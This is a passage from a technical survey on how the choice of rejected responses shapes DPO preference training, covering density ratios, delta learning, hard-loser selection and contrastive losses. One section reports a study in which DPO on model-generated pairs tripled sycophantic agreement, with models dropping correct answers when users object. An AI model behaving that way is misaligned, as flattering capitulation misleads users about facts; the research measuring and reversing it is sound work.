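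The paper's experiment still agrees with the theorem, since fine-tuning on the winners alone produced nearly all of the improvement. The experiment started from the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, which has a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 12.7%. On prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, further fine-tuning on the winners raised this to 35.8%, and DPO with the same winners and fresh losers raised it to 37.6%. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, the figures were 18.7% and 19.0%.

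An older checkpoint of the same model is a similar source of losers. Losers that a developer generates from the model before training become samples from an older checkpoint after the first update. If the current model writes the winners, the ratio measures what changed between the two checkpoints, and DPO pushes the policy further in that direction, continuing both useful changes and side effects such as longer answers.

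If the winners come from elsewhere, losers sampled from an old checkpoint can make DPO correct errors the model no longer makes. Suppose the winner source and the current model both give a one-line answer 2% of the time, but the old checkpoint gave it 20% of the time, so the winner-to-loser density ratio is 0.1. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy cuts the probability of the one-line answer by a factor of ten billion relative to a response with a ratio of 1, even though the current model's rate already matched the winner source's.

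### A smaller model of the same family

The best-supported source of losers is a weaker model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that preference optimization can improve a model even when neither response in a pair is better than what the model already writes, as long as the winner is better than the loser in some informative way. Its recipe takes every winner from one small model and every loser from the next smaller model in the same family, with no judge. The log-ratio then rewards whatever the larger model does more often than the smaller one, and habits the two share largely cancel.

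The fine-tuned 8B Tülu 3 model was trained on such pairs and compared with the official Tülu 3 model, whose developers had used GPT-4o to judge responses from models as large as 72B parameters.

| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 pairs with GPT-4o as judge | 63.0 |

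The 3B Qwen model averages only 57.5 on these benchmarks, and the 1.5B model averages 45.8. The GPT-4o labels had cost about $10,000, while the size rule costs nothing. When Geng and colleagues relabeled their best dataset with GPT-4o, its labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on them gave an average of 62.9. The recipe also raised the fine-tuned 7B OLMo 2 model's score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for judged data.

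The formula for the optimum makes this less surprising. The policy starts from the reference model, and $p$ enters only through the ratio $p/q$, which can favor good answers even when both sources are mediocre.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, where each model is a vector of weights and its accuracy depends on its angle to the true vector. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of these angles for the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels improves it, given enough dimensions and a suitable number of steps, if

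$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,e,$$

where $e$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. The left side depends on the gap between the teachers, however bad both may be. In high dimensions unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so $e$ is usually close to zero. Language models train on much of the same text, though, and their errors need not be unrelated. The dangerous flaws are those that the student already has and that the larger teacher has more often than the smaller one.

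The winner can also come from the model being trained. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B, which raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The direction of these changes fits the theory, but the gain of 0.4 points is small.

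*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) is a reason for caution about gains of this size. It trained an 8B Nemotron model on pairs of maths solutions from a 4B one, in all four combinations of correct and incorrect winners and losers. Every combination, even preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones, raised accuracy from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. When both solutions are incorrect and come from the same model, $p$ and $q$ should be nearly equal and the optimal policy should stay at the reference. Something other than the contrast in correctness must therefore account for much of the gain.

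The recipe has also failed. When Geng and colleagues paired the 72B Qwen model with the 32B or 14B one, the trained model scored lower than before training. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) got poor results with many pairs in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Using the prompts from the 1B OLMo 2 model's preference dataset, they compared the original responses, which came from many models and were evaluated by a judge, with responses from one larger and one smaller model. The judged data raised the fine-tuned 1B model's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, from 38.75%, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. They attribute the failure to cues that reveal which model wrote a response, since a fixed pair repeats the same cues throughout the dataset.

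One remedy was to use responses from nine models without adding a judge. The models were sorted into three tiers by benchmark score, and each winner came from a higher tier than its loser. The average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.55 to 1.45 for Qwen2 1.5B, but Mistral 7B did not benefit. The middle tier supplies both winners and losers, which removes some of its models' habits from the density ratio between winners and losers. The gains were still well below those from judged data.

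The two papers used different generators and prompts and trained different models, and neither isolates why one found results on par with judged data while the other found much worse results. A developer who wants to use a single pair should therefore first compare it with a pool in a small test.

### Delta learning in Olmo 3 and later models

The Olmo 3 pairs also use delta learning, but with a much wider gap between the two models: the winners come from Qwen3 32B and the losers from Qwen3 0.6B. For the 7B reasoning model, each response in a pair includes the chain of reasoning before the answer. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that after DPO, this model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition rose from 57.6% to 62.7%, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose from 67.8 to 75.1. But its score on MATH, another mathematics benchmark, fell from 94.4 to 92.4, and its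 score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, fell from 77.9 to 75.9. Reinforcement learning after DPO raised both of these scores above their pre-DPO levels.

The 7B chat model's dataset combines 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen3 models, another 125,000 for which GPT-4.1 selected winners and losers from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

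Blank and colleagues used this dataset to study sycophantic agreement, a flaw in which a model answers a factual question correctly and then abandons the answer because the user objects. Larger models tend to do this more often than smaller ones, and Qwen3 32B does it 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. They measured the rate on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with 11 different objections. The fine-tuned Olmo 3 model gave in about 12% of the time. After DPO on the Qwen3 pairs, it gave in 35% of the time, and after DPO on the same pairs with winners and losers swapped, it gave in 0.6% of the time.

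The pairs contain no examples of a model giving up a correct answer. Only 4% of the full dataset is multi-turn conversations, and a search of those found none. Fine-tuning on the winners alone produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy. Blank and colleagues also trained 15 models on pairs from three model families. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

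This is strong evidence that DPO on real text learns something close to $\log(p/q)$. Swapping the sources reverses the sign of the log-ratio, and it also reversed the effect on the model. The ratio of sycophancy rates is only a rough proxy for the density ratio of whole responses, which may explain some of the remaining variation.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a second model trained on the 7B reasoning pairs from Olmo 3. Plain DPO left it less accurate than the fine-tuned checkpoint. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and a load-balancing mechanism keeps all of them in use. The top-ranked subnetwork differed from the fine-tuned model's for 54% of tokens when this mechanism was on during DPO, and for 5% when it was off. After adjustments that included switching it off, DPO improved response quality and preserved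 reasoning. A drop in accuracy after DPO can therefore come from the training setup as well as from the pairs.

### Edited winners and responses to other prompts

When a developer makes the loser by damaging the winner, the two responses are nearly identical, and the text they share cancels from the comparison. The reward then favors responses without the inserted flaw. The simple ratio $p/q$ doesn't apply to these pairs, and if the edits only go from winner to loser, DPO has no finite optimum.

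Geng and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on pairs that differed only in the number of bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 headings per response. DPO on pairs with three headings in the winner and two in the loser raised this to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Fine-tuning on the three-heading responses lowered the number to 4.4. DPO lowered it to 1.1 when the winner had two headings and the loser had three, and left it nearly unchanged at 6.1 when both had three. The model trained on three-over-two pairs had learned to add headings without learning when to stop, as the analysis of one-way edits predicts. A developer who inserts errors of one kind should check whether the model goes too far in avoiding them, for instance by repeatedly rechecking its arithmetic.

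The cheapest losers are responses that the winner source wrote for other prompts, since the dataset already contains them. Ma and Collins draw their noise in this way. The loser distribution is then the winner distribution averaged over all prompts, $q(y)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[p(y\mid x')\big]$, and the reward becomes

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y)},$$

which information theory calls the pointwise mutual information between prompt and response. It measures how much likelier a response becomes once the prompt is known.

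Such a reward favors relevance and is a poor guide to correctness. If a request for more details makes up 5% of winners for every prompt, its ratio is 1 and its reward is zero. A correct answer that makes up 5% of winners for this prompt and 0.001% overall has a ratio of 5,000 and a reward of 8.5. A common wrong answer that makes up 1% here and 0.0002% overall has the same reward. These losers can train a model to stay on topic, but most models already do so before preference optimization, and a classifier can tell these winners from losers without using the details of the answer.

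### Finding the losers for a given target

Won and colleagues turned the problem around. They fixed a target policy $\pi^*$, took the winners from the reference model, and derived the loser distribution with which DPO reaches the target:

$$q(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The assumption about the winners roughly holds when the developer has fine-tuned the reference on them.

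The proof compares the best score, which is $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/q)$ plus a constant given how the pairs are generated, with the implicit reward at the target, which is $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. DPO has its optimum at the target exactly when the two differ only by a constant for each prompt, and solving for $q$ gives the formula. Each step is reversible, so for a given reference, target and $\beta$, no other loser distribution puts the optimum at the target.

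In log-probabilities, the reference model lies between the ideal losers and the target:

$$\log q=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}-\beta\big(\log\pi^*-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)+\text{constant}.$$

The losers should be worse than the reference in the ways that the target is better, but only $\beta$ times as far from the reference. Suppose the reference gives responses A, B and C probabilities of $(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.2)$, and the developer wants $(0.7,\,0.2,\,0.1)$. At $\beta=1$, the ideal loser distribution is about $(0.30,\,0.37,\,0.33)$. At $\beta=0.1$, it is about $(0.48,\,0.31,\,0.21)$, which is hard to distinguish from the reference. Using the $\beta=1$ losers at $\beta=0.1$ would give a policy that writes A 99.96% of the time.

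At commonly used values of $\beta$, the target is moderate only if the losers are just slightly worse than the winners. The gap between a 0.6B model's losers and a 32B model's winners is far too large for that. If such a run still produces a sensible model, the small number of training steps and the limits of the network must have kept it from reaching the optimum.

The formula can't be used directly to generate losers, because it requires the target policy's probabilities. Won and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest approximating the target over several rounds with the help of strong teachers. The formula is more useful for checking a planned run, since a developer can use it to estimate the target that a given loser source and $\beta$ imply.

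The formula, at $\beta=1$, also produced the losers for their synthetic test, which had 32 classes in place of responses. With scores $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model and $\theta^*$ for the target, the losers had scores $2\theta_{\text{ref}}-\theta^*$. DPO came closer to the known target than four other losses did. Of those four, SLiC uses a hinge loss on the difference in log-probabilities, ORPO adds an odds-ratio term to fine-tuning, SimPO compares average log-probabilities per token with a required margin, and Cal-DPO adds a term that ties implicit rewards to fixed values.

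Won and colleagues searched over settings for each alternative, with 16 combinations for SLiC and 12 for SimPO, and kept the one that came closest to the target at any point in training. DPO still came closest for every target they tried. But they had built the losers for DPO's score function, so the result is weak evidence about which loss works best when the losers come from a convenient model and nobody knows the target.

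### Winner quality and loser quality

A developer with a limited budget has to decide whether to spend it on better winners or on more carefully chosen losers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* comes down on the side of the winners. Its theoretical argument starts from the density-ratio optimum, which it derives without the Bradley-Terry model, and notes that the same policy minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

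Suppose two loser sources differ only on responses that the winner source rarely produces. If a response has probability 0.001 among winners, its ratio is 0.01 when $q$ is 0.1 and about 0.003 when $q$ is 0.3, so the policy rarely produces it in either case.

The argument fails if the loser source produces the response even less often. With $q=0.0001$, the same response has a ratio of 10, and DPO promotes it. The argument also doesn't apply to loser sources that assign different probabilities to common winners, as the two in the reordering example do for A.

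For the main experiment, a reward model ranked five responses to each prompt from best to worst, and the paper trained the 8B Tülu 3 model on different combinations. These are judged pairs. The length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates, from a starting point of 12.7%, were:

| Winner | Loser | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| best | worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| best | low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
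| best | medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| best | high | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| high | worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| medium | worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| low | worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback, changing the losers moved the win rate by 2.9 points and changing the winners moved it by 10.7.

In a further experiment, two datasets had losers with nearly identical average reward scores, but the winners in one scored 3.0 points higher. The better winners raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 21.3% to 29.2%. A third dataset had the same better winners but losers that scored 3.2 points higher, and its win rate was slightly lower, at 28.4%. For a similar change in reward score, the win rate changed about ten times as much when the winners differed as when the losers did.

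Yet $p$ and $q$ enter the density ratio on equal terms, so doubling $q$ for a response has the same effect on its reward as halving $p$. The asymmetry probably arises because better winners change the responses that the policy moves toward, while worse losers mostly raise $q$ on text that the policy would rarely write anyway. The paper doesn't test this explanation directly.

The finding also concerns only quality as scored by a reward model. Two sources of losers with the same average score can still differ in length, tone or willingness to give in to a user, and each difference affects the ratio. For example, losers from a less sycophantic model would make the trained model more sycophantic, whatever their reward score.

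Geng and colleagues also found a limit on the value of better winners. In their 21 datasets, built from seven Qwen 2.5 models, winners from stronger models brought little further gain once the winner source was about as good as the model in training. This result is partly compatible with that of *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, because the two papers used different measures. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, the largest effect was on AlpacaEval, where another model judges the answers, while accuracy on the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K varied by less than two points across the winner tiers on UltraFeedback. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, most of which have fixed correct answers. Much stronger winners are therefore more worthwhile when the goal is answers that a judge prefers than when the goal is accuracy.

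## Choosing how hard the losers are and how many to use

The formula for the optimal policy describes the result of an ideal run with unlimited data. Real runs have limited pairs and steps, and some pairs change the model far more than others. A pair's effect depends largely on how hard its loser is. A loser is harder when its current score is higher relative to the winner's.

### Why easy losers lose their effect

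The weight of a pair in the DPO gradient, $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$, is the probability that the policy, used as a classifier, assigns to the wrong order. It is 0.88 when the loser's implicit reward is higher by 2, 0.5 when the two rewards are equal, 0.12 when the winner's is higher by 2, and 0.007 when the winner's is higher by 5.

The gap on an easy pair therefore grows quickly at first and then very slowly. If nothing else affects the pair and the gradients of the log-probabilities stay the same, the time needed to reach a gap of $t$ is proportional to $t+e^t-1$. Going from 2 to 5 takes about 17 times as long as going from 0 to 2.

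The larger problem is that each pair has only one weight, which applies to every difference between its two responses. Suppose a small model opens all of its answers with the same phrase, and the winners never contain it. The policy can reach a gap of 5 on every pair just by making that phrase less likely. If one of the losers also contains a factual error, the gradient that discourages the error is by then about 75 times weaker than at the start of training.

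*PEA-DPO* (2026) found signs of this in models that take both images and text. It made the rejected half of a pair by altering the image. Blacking out the whole image, which makes the pair very easy, gave worse results than removing only the part relevant to the question. The paper was proposing the second method, so the comparison was not neutral.

For questions with a known answer, developers can get hard losers with little effort. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) sampled 16 answers per question from the base model and used the most frequent wrong one as the loser, with the correct answer as the winner. This concentrates the loser distribution on the model's most common mistake. If the model gives one wrong answer 30% of the time and another 10% of the time, the first becomes the loser in about 90% of sets of 16 samples, compared with 75% if the developer picks a wrong sample at random. The most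 common mistake may change during training, so the chosen loser can go out of date.

### Selecting hard losers during training

Chen, Liu and colleagues proposed a method called MC-PO that chooses the loser again at every step. It builds on their reweighted loser distribution, $p_\theta=\mu\,e^{\hat r}/Z_\theta$, where $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies candidate losers. They fit $p_\theta$ to the winners by maximum likelihood, and the gradient of the negative log-likelihood of a winner $y_0$ is

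$$-\nabla\hat r(x,y_0)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla\hat r(x,y)\big].$$

The first term raises the winner's score. The second comes from the normalizing constant $Z_\theta$ and lowers the scores of responses that are currently likely under $p_\theta$. The losers are used to estimate this second term. Drawing them at random from $\mu$ is inefficient if $p_\theta$ puts most of its probability on a few high-scoring responses.

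MC-PO takes its remedy from contrastive divergence, a method that Hinton introduced in 2002 for models with unknown normalizing constants. Each step works as follows:

1. Take the winner $y_0$ and $L$ candidates $y_1,\dots,y_L$ from $\mu$.
2. Give each response the weight $w_i=e^{\hat r(x,y_i)}/\sum_{j=0}^{L}e^{\hat r(x,y_j)}$, using the current policy.
3. Draw one response with these probabilities and use it as the loser.
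4. Update the policy with the DPO loss.

If the winner is excluded, five candidates with scores of 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1 would be drawn with probabilities of 59%, 22%, 8%, 8% and 3%. The published algorithm includes the winner, and drawing it produces no update because the two responses are then identical. In the offline version, the candidates stay the same throughout training while their weights change. Computing the weights adds about 30% to the training time.

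For two of their three starting models, Chen, Liu and colleagues used the Nectar dataset, which has seven ranked responses per prompt. They took the top-ranked response as the winner, dropped the second because it might be nearly as good, and kept the other five as candidate losers. DPO used one of the five at random. The third model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote its own responses, and a larger model picked the winner. All of this is judged data, though the selection step would work the same way with synthetic losers. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the win rate, in percent, over three runs.

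| Starting model | Benchmark | DPO | MC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | AlpacaEval | 25.1 ± 6.8 | 30.9 ± 0.9 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | Arena-Hard | 42.0 ± 11.9 | 52.8 ± 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | AlpacaEval | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 35.8 ± 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Arena-Hard | 60.3 ± 2.1 | 63.8 ± 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval | 64.2 ± 1.0 | 66.9 ± 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 75.9 ± 0.8 | 76.7 ± 0.2 |

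MC-PO also beat nine other offline methods in five of the six comparisons. But DPO's results varied so much between runs that the size of the gain is still uncertain after three runs.

In an ablation on the fine-tuned Llama model, Chen, Liu and colleagues replaced the random draw with a fixed rule. Always taking the lowest-scoring candidate gave low and erratic win rates, while always taking the highest-scoring one worked as well as sampling when all five candidates were available. Removing the best-ranked candidates from the dataset made both sampling and the highest-score rule worse. This suggests that highly ranked losers are useful, though the removal also left fewer candidates to choose from.

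Hard losers are not always useful for training. Chen, Liu and colleagues swapped two tokens in each winner and added the altered copy to the candidates. When they always used this copy as the loser, the fine-tuned Llama model won only 1.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons. Random selection from the contaminated set gave 23.6%, and MC-PO gave 29.0%, both well below the results with clean candidates. They say MC-PO did better because it avoids near copies. That explanation is doubtful, because a near copy shares almost all of its tokens with the winner, so its implicit reward should rise along with the winner's and make MC-PO more likely to select it.

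### How selection changes the optimum

The likelihood gradient contains no factor $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$, so if the loser is a sample from $p_\theta$, its gradient should have a weight of one. MC-PO instead puts the selected loser into the DPO loss, which applies that factor, so hardness counts twice, in the selection and in the gradient.

Counting it twice changes the policy to which the method converges. (The following calculation is not in the paper.) With many candidates, the selected losers come from $q_\theta\propto\mu\,e^{\hat r}$. The gradient does not pass through the selection step, so DPO treats $q_\theta$ like any other loser source and moves the score toward $\log(p/q_\theta)$ plus a constant. Training can settle only where the score and the loser source are consistent with each other:

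$$\hat r=\log\frac{p}{q_\theta}+\text{constant}=\log\frac{p}{\mu}-\hat r+\text{constant},$$

which gives

$$\hat r=\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{\mu}+\text{constant},\qquad \pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{p}{\mu}\right)^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

Random losers from the same pool would give the full $\log(p/\mu)$, so selecting hard losers has the same optimum as using random losers with $\beta$ doubled. In the three-response example with the reference model as the pool and $\beta=1$, the policy settles at about $(0.37,\,0.29,\,0.34)$ and does not reach the winner distribution.

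The factor of one half does not require many candidates if the winner is among them, as in the published algorithm. Consider two responses $a$ and $b$ in the same set. The updates that favor $a$ over $b$ balance the opposite ones when

$$p(a)\,\mu(b)\,e^{\hat r_b}\,\sigma(\hat r_b-\hat r_a)=p(b)\,\mu(a)\,e^{\hat r_a}\,\sigma(\hat r_a-\hat r_b),$$

and solving for $\hat r_a-\hat r_b$ gives half the difference of the log-ratios for any $L$. Without the winner in the set, a single candidate gives the full log-ratio, since there is nothing to select, and the factor approaches one half as the set grows. A developer who wants the original target can halve $\beta$, or remove the factor $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$ from the gradient and rely on selection alone.

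In the benchmark comparison, Chen, Liu and colleagues tuned the learning rate but fixed $\beta=0.01$ for every method that uses it, so MC-PO had the same target as DPO would have had at 0.02. Part of MC-PO's gain may come from this milder target. Selection is also weak at such a small $\beta$. If the log-ratios of two candidates differ by 30, their selection probabilities differ by a factor of only $e^{0.3}\approx1.35$.

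Isolating the effect of hardness requires keeping more things constant. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) trains each student model with the same prompts, winners, starting checkpoint and training budget, and changes only how it constructs the losers. Even this design can't separate two effects, because changing the source of the losers changes both the hardness of the pairs and the density ratio that DPO learns.

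### More losers per prompt

The ranking loss has the same optimum for any number of randomly drawn losers. Extra losers only make the estimate less noisy, and the benefit shrinks quickly. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen, 2022) summarizes classical results for the binary loss that give a sense of the scale. If the noise has the same distribution as the data, with $\nu$ noise samples per data sample, the mean squared error is $1+1/\nu$ times that of maximum likelihood. The factor is 2 with one noise sample, 1.5 with two, 1.33 with three and 1.1 with ten.

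Those figures apply to a fixed number of data samples. If compute limits the total number of samples instead, Chehab and colleagues prove that one noise sample per data sample is best when the noise matches the data. For the other noise distributions they tried, the best share of noise was generally below one half. Extra losers are thus most worthwhile when winners are scarce and losers take little compute to generate, as is common when a small model writes the losers.

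Using more losers has brought modest gains in language model experiments. Chen, Liu and colleagues raised the number of losers in the loss from one to three with the fine-tuned Llama model. With random losers, this increased the AlpacaEval win rate from 33.7% to 34.4% and the Arena-Hard win rate from 60.3% to 61.2%. With losers selected by MC-PO, the rates rose from 35.8% to 37.4% and from 63.8% to 66.2%, respectively.

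In *Noise Contrastive Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues tested larger sets with InfoNCA, their version of the ranking loss for responses with numerical ratings. They kept the best of the four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and varied how many of the others they used. The score on MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, rose from 7.38 with two responses to 7.59 with three and 7.63 with four. The AlpacaEval win rate fell from 90.7% with two to 90.2% with three, then rose to 92.4% with four. InfoNCA also uses GPT-4's rating of every response, so each added response brought a new rating. Synthetic losers have no ratings, so adding more of them may help less.

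Splitting a set of responses into separate DPO pairs is a poor substitute for using the whole set in one loss. In Chen, He and colleagues' experiments, DPO scored 7.34 on MT-bench with one pair per prompt, 7.22 with the best response paired with each of the other three, and 7.38 with all six possible pairs. Chen, Liu and colleagues also paired each Nectar winner with all of its candidates. Training took four times as long, and the win rates of 34.2% and 59.6% were about the same as for DPO with one random loser.

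### Score gaps with one pair per prompt

The score gap on a pair that always has the same winner still grows without bound when extra losers are added. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace this growth to the Bradley-Terry model, under which one response can always beat another only if its reward is infinitely higher. The optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$.

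The data can look this one-sided even when judges disagree. If 80% of people prefer the first of two responses, three randomly chosen judges will all prefer it about half the time, and with only one judge the record is always unanimous. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) makes the same point about the usual dataset with two recorded responses per prompt, while with synthetic losers the label is one-sided from the start.

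Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed the effect with three responses and one comparison for each pair. The first response beat both others, and the second beat the third. After 18,000 steps, DPO always chose the first response at every $\beta$ they tried. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses a squared loss that pulls the difference in log-ratios toward $1/(2\beta)$, so a large $\beta$ kept the policy close to the reference model. They also argue that RLHF with a separate reward model is less prone to this problem, because developers regularize the reward model and its scores stay finite.

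Features that many pairs share can keep the gap finite. Suppose that, among pairs where exactly one response has a section heading, the response with the heading wins 80% of the time. The best score for having a heading is then $\log 4\approx1.4$, and training can converge to it. If the response with the heading always wins, the best score is infinite. The scores that keep growing are therefore those of features that separate the two sources perfectly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard way to limit this growth.

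Held-out pairs can help a developer decide when to stop. The theory in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) centers on how often the trained policy ranks unseen pairs correctly. If the gap grows on the training pairs but not on held-out ones, the model is memorizing. If it grows on both but the answers don't improve, the model has probably learned a cue that distinguishes the sources but doesn't make the answers more useful.

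*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) observed that widening the gap helps only up to a point that depends on the pairs. It trained models with DPO on hard questions, using correct solutions as winners and incorrect ones as losers. When the model itself judged which solutions to pair, results kept improving as the gap grew for longer than with random pairing. Compared with fine-tuning on all correct solutions, DPO with self-judged pairs raised accuracy on a single attempt by 4.8 points but lowered the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 11 points. This suggests that the policy had narrowed to fewer kinds of solution.

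### The most efficient noise

Chehab and colleagues show that, even in very simple problems, noise that is indistinguishable from the data is not generally optimal for noise-contrastive estimation. Generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to fool a classifier, popularized the idea that such noise works best. In preference training, following that idea would mean making losers as hard as possible.

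They measured the error of the estimated parameter for a fixed number of samples. To estimate the variance of a zero-mean Gaussian from equal numbers of data and noise samples, the best Gaussian noise has 3.84 times the variance of the data. Without the restriction to Gaussians, and with many noise samples per data sample, the best noise for data of variance $\theta$ is

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,|x^2-\theta|.$$

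This distribution gives more weight to values that are common in the data and whose probability changes quickly with the parameter. It gives little weight to values near $\pm\sqrt\theta$, where samples carry almost no information because a small change in the variance leaves the density unchanged. According to the paper's formulas, compared with using noise that matches the data, this choice removes about 53% of NCE's extra error over maximum likelihood. A follow-up, *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), found that the best noise has a similar shape when there are equal numbers of data and noise samples.

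The analogy with NCE suggests using losers that the winner source might plausibly write but that differ from the winner in whatever the policy still has to learn. However, the choice of noise in NCE affects only the precision of the estimate, while the choice of loser source in DPO also changes the optimum. Losers that train the policy faster may therefore train it toward a different target.

### Samplers for judged pairs

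With judged pairs, the choice of responses doesn't change the optimum as long as the Bradley-Terry model holds, so researchers can study its effect on training speed separately. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) does this and arrives at nearly the opposite of MC-PO's rule. Its sampler draws some pairs uniformly. In the others, it favors a high implicit reward for one response and a low implicit reward for the other, which makes wide gaps more common.

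The reason is the slope of the logistic function. Near the solution, an error in a score gap changes the predicted preference by the error times this slope, which is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.10 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. Errors on wide-gap pairs therefore produce weak gradients and take longer to correct. Sampling those pairs more often makes up for the weak gradients. After five updates, the proven bound on the remaining error is about 0.07 for uniform sampling and $2\times10^{-7}$ for the mixed sampler. The proof assumes exact gradients, a separate score for every response, and rewards between 0 and 1.

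The advantage was much smaller for language models. Shi and colleagues ran three rounds of training on two prompt sets and used the same reward model to label the pairs and measure the final win rates.

| Source of the responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Most of the improvement came from using the current policy's responses, and the mixed sampler's further gain on Iterative-Prompt was no larger than the variation between runs.

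When a judge picks the winner, pairs with a wide score gap are informative because the judge occasionally prefers the lower-scoring response. The frequency of these reversals determines how large the gap should be. With synthetic losers, reversals occur only where the two sources overlap. If the winner source never produces responses like the losers, oversampling wide-gap pairs only pushes the scores further apart.

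## Choosing between a ranking loss and a binary loss

DPO is a ranking loss, but noise-contrastive estimation also has a binary form. With the implicit reward $\hat r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score, the two losses for a pair are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ranking}}=-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{binary}}=-\log\sigma(\hat r_w)-\log\sigma(-\hat r_l).$$

The ranking loss determines only differences between scores, while the binary loss determines each score. As a result, the binary loss gives more control over the winner's probability but is harder to use when $\beta$ is not 1.

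### InfoNCA and NCA

Chen, He and colleagues extended both forms to $K$ responses with numerical ratings $r_1,\dots,r_K$. Their ranking loss, InfoNCA, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}\,\log\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}}.$$

The first fraction is a soft label, and the reward temperature $\alpha$ sets how evenly the labels are spread. Two responses rated 8 and 6 get labels of 0.73 and 0.27 at $\alpha=2$, and of 0.98 and 0.02 at $\alpha=0.5$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the best response gets a label of 1 and the others get 0, so only one term of the sum remains. With two responses, that term is $-\log\big(e^{\hat r_w}/(e^{\hat r_w}+e^{\hat r_l})\big)$, which is the DPO loss.

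The experiments used $\alpha=0.01$ by default. At this setting, a gap of half a point on a ten-point scale gives the lower-rated response a label of about $e^{-50}$. InfoNCA is then practically a ranking loss with one winner and several unrated losers, the form that suits synthetic losers.

The binary counterpart, NCA, uses the same soft labels but scores each response separately. For a pair and a vanishing $\alpha$ it becomes

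$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\log\sigma(\hat r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_l).$$

The binary loss also includes a term that lowers the winner's score, because its derivation treats both responses as samples from the reference model. On a pair that always has the same winner, the gradients that raise and lower the winner's score cancel at $\hat r_w=\log 2$, whereas the DPO loss has no such stopping point. At $\beta=1$, the policy then gives the winner twice the probability that the reference model does.

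### Why winners lose probability under DPO

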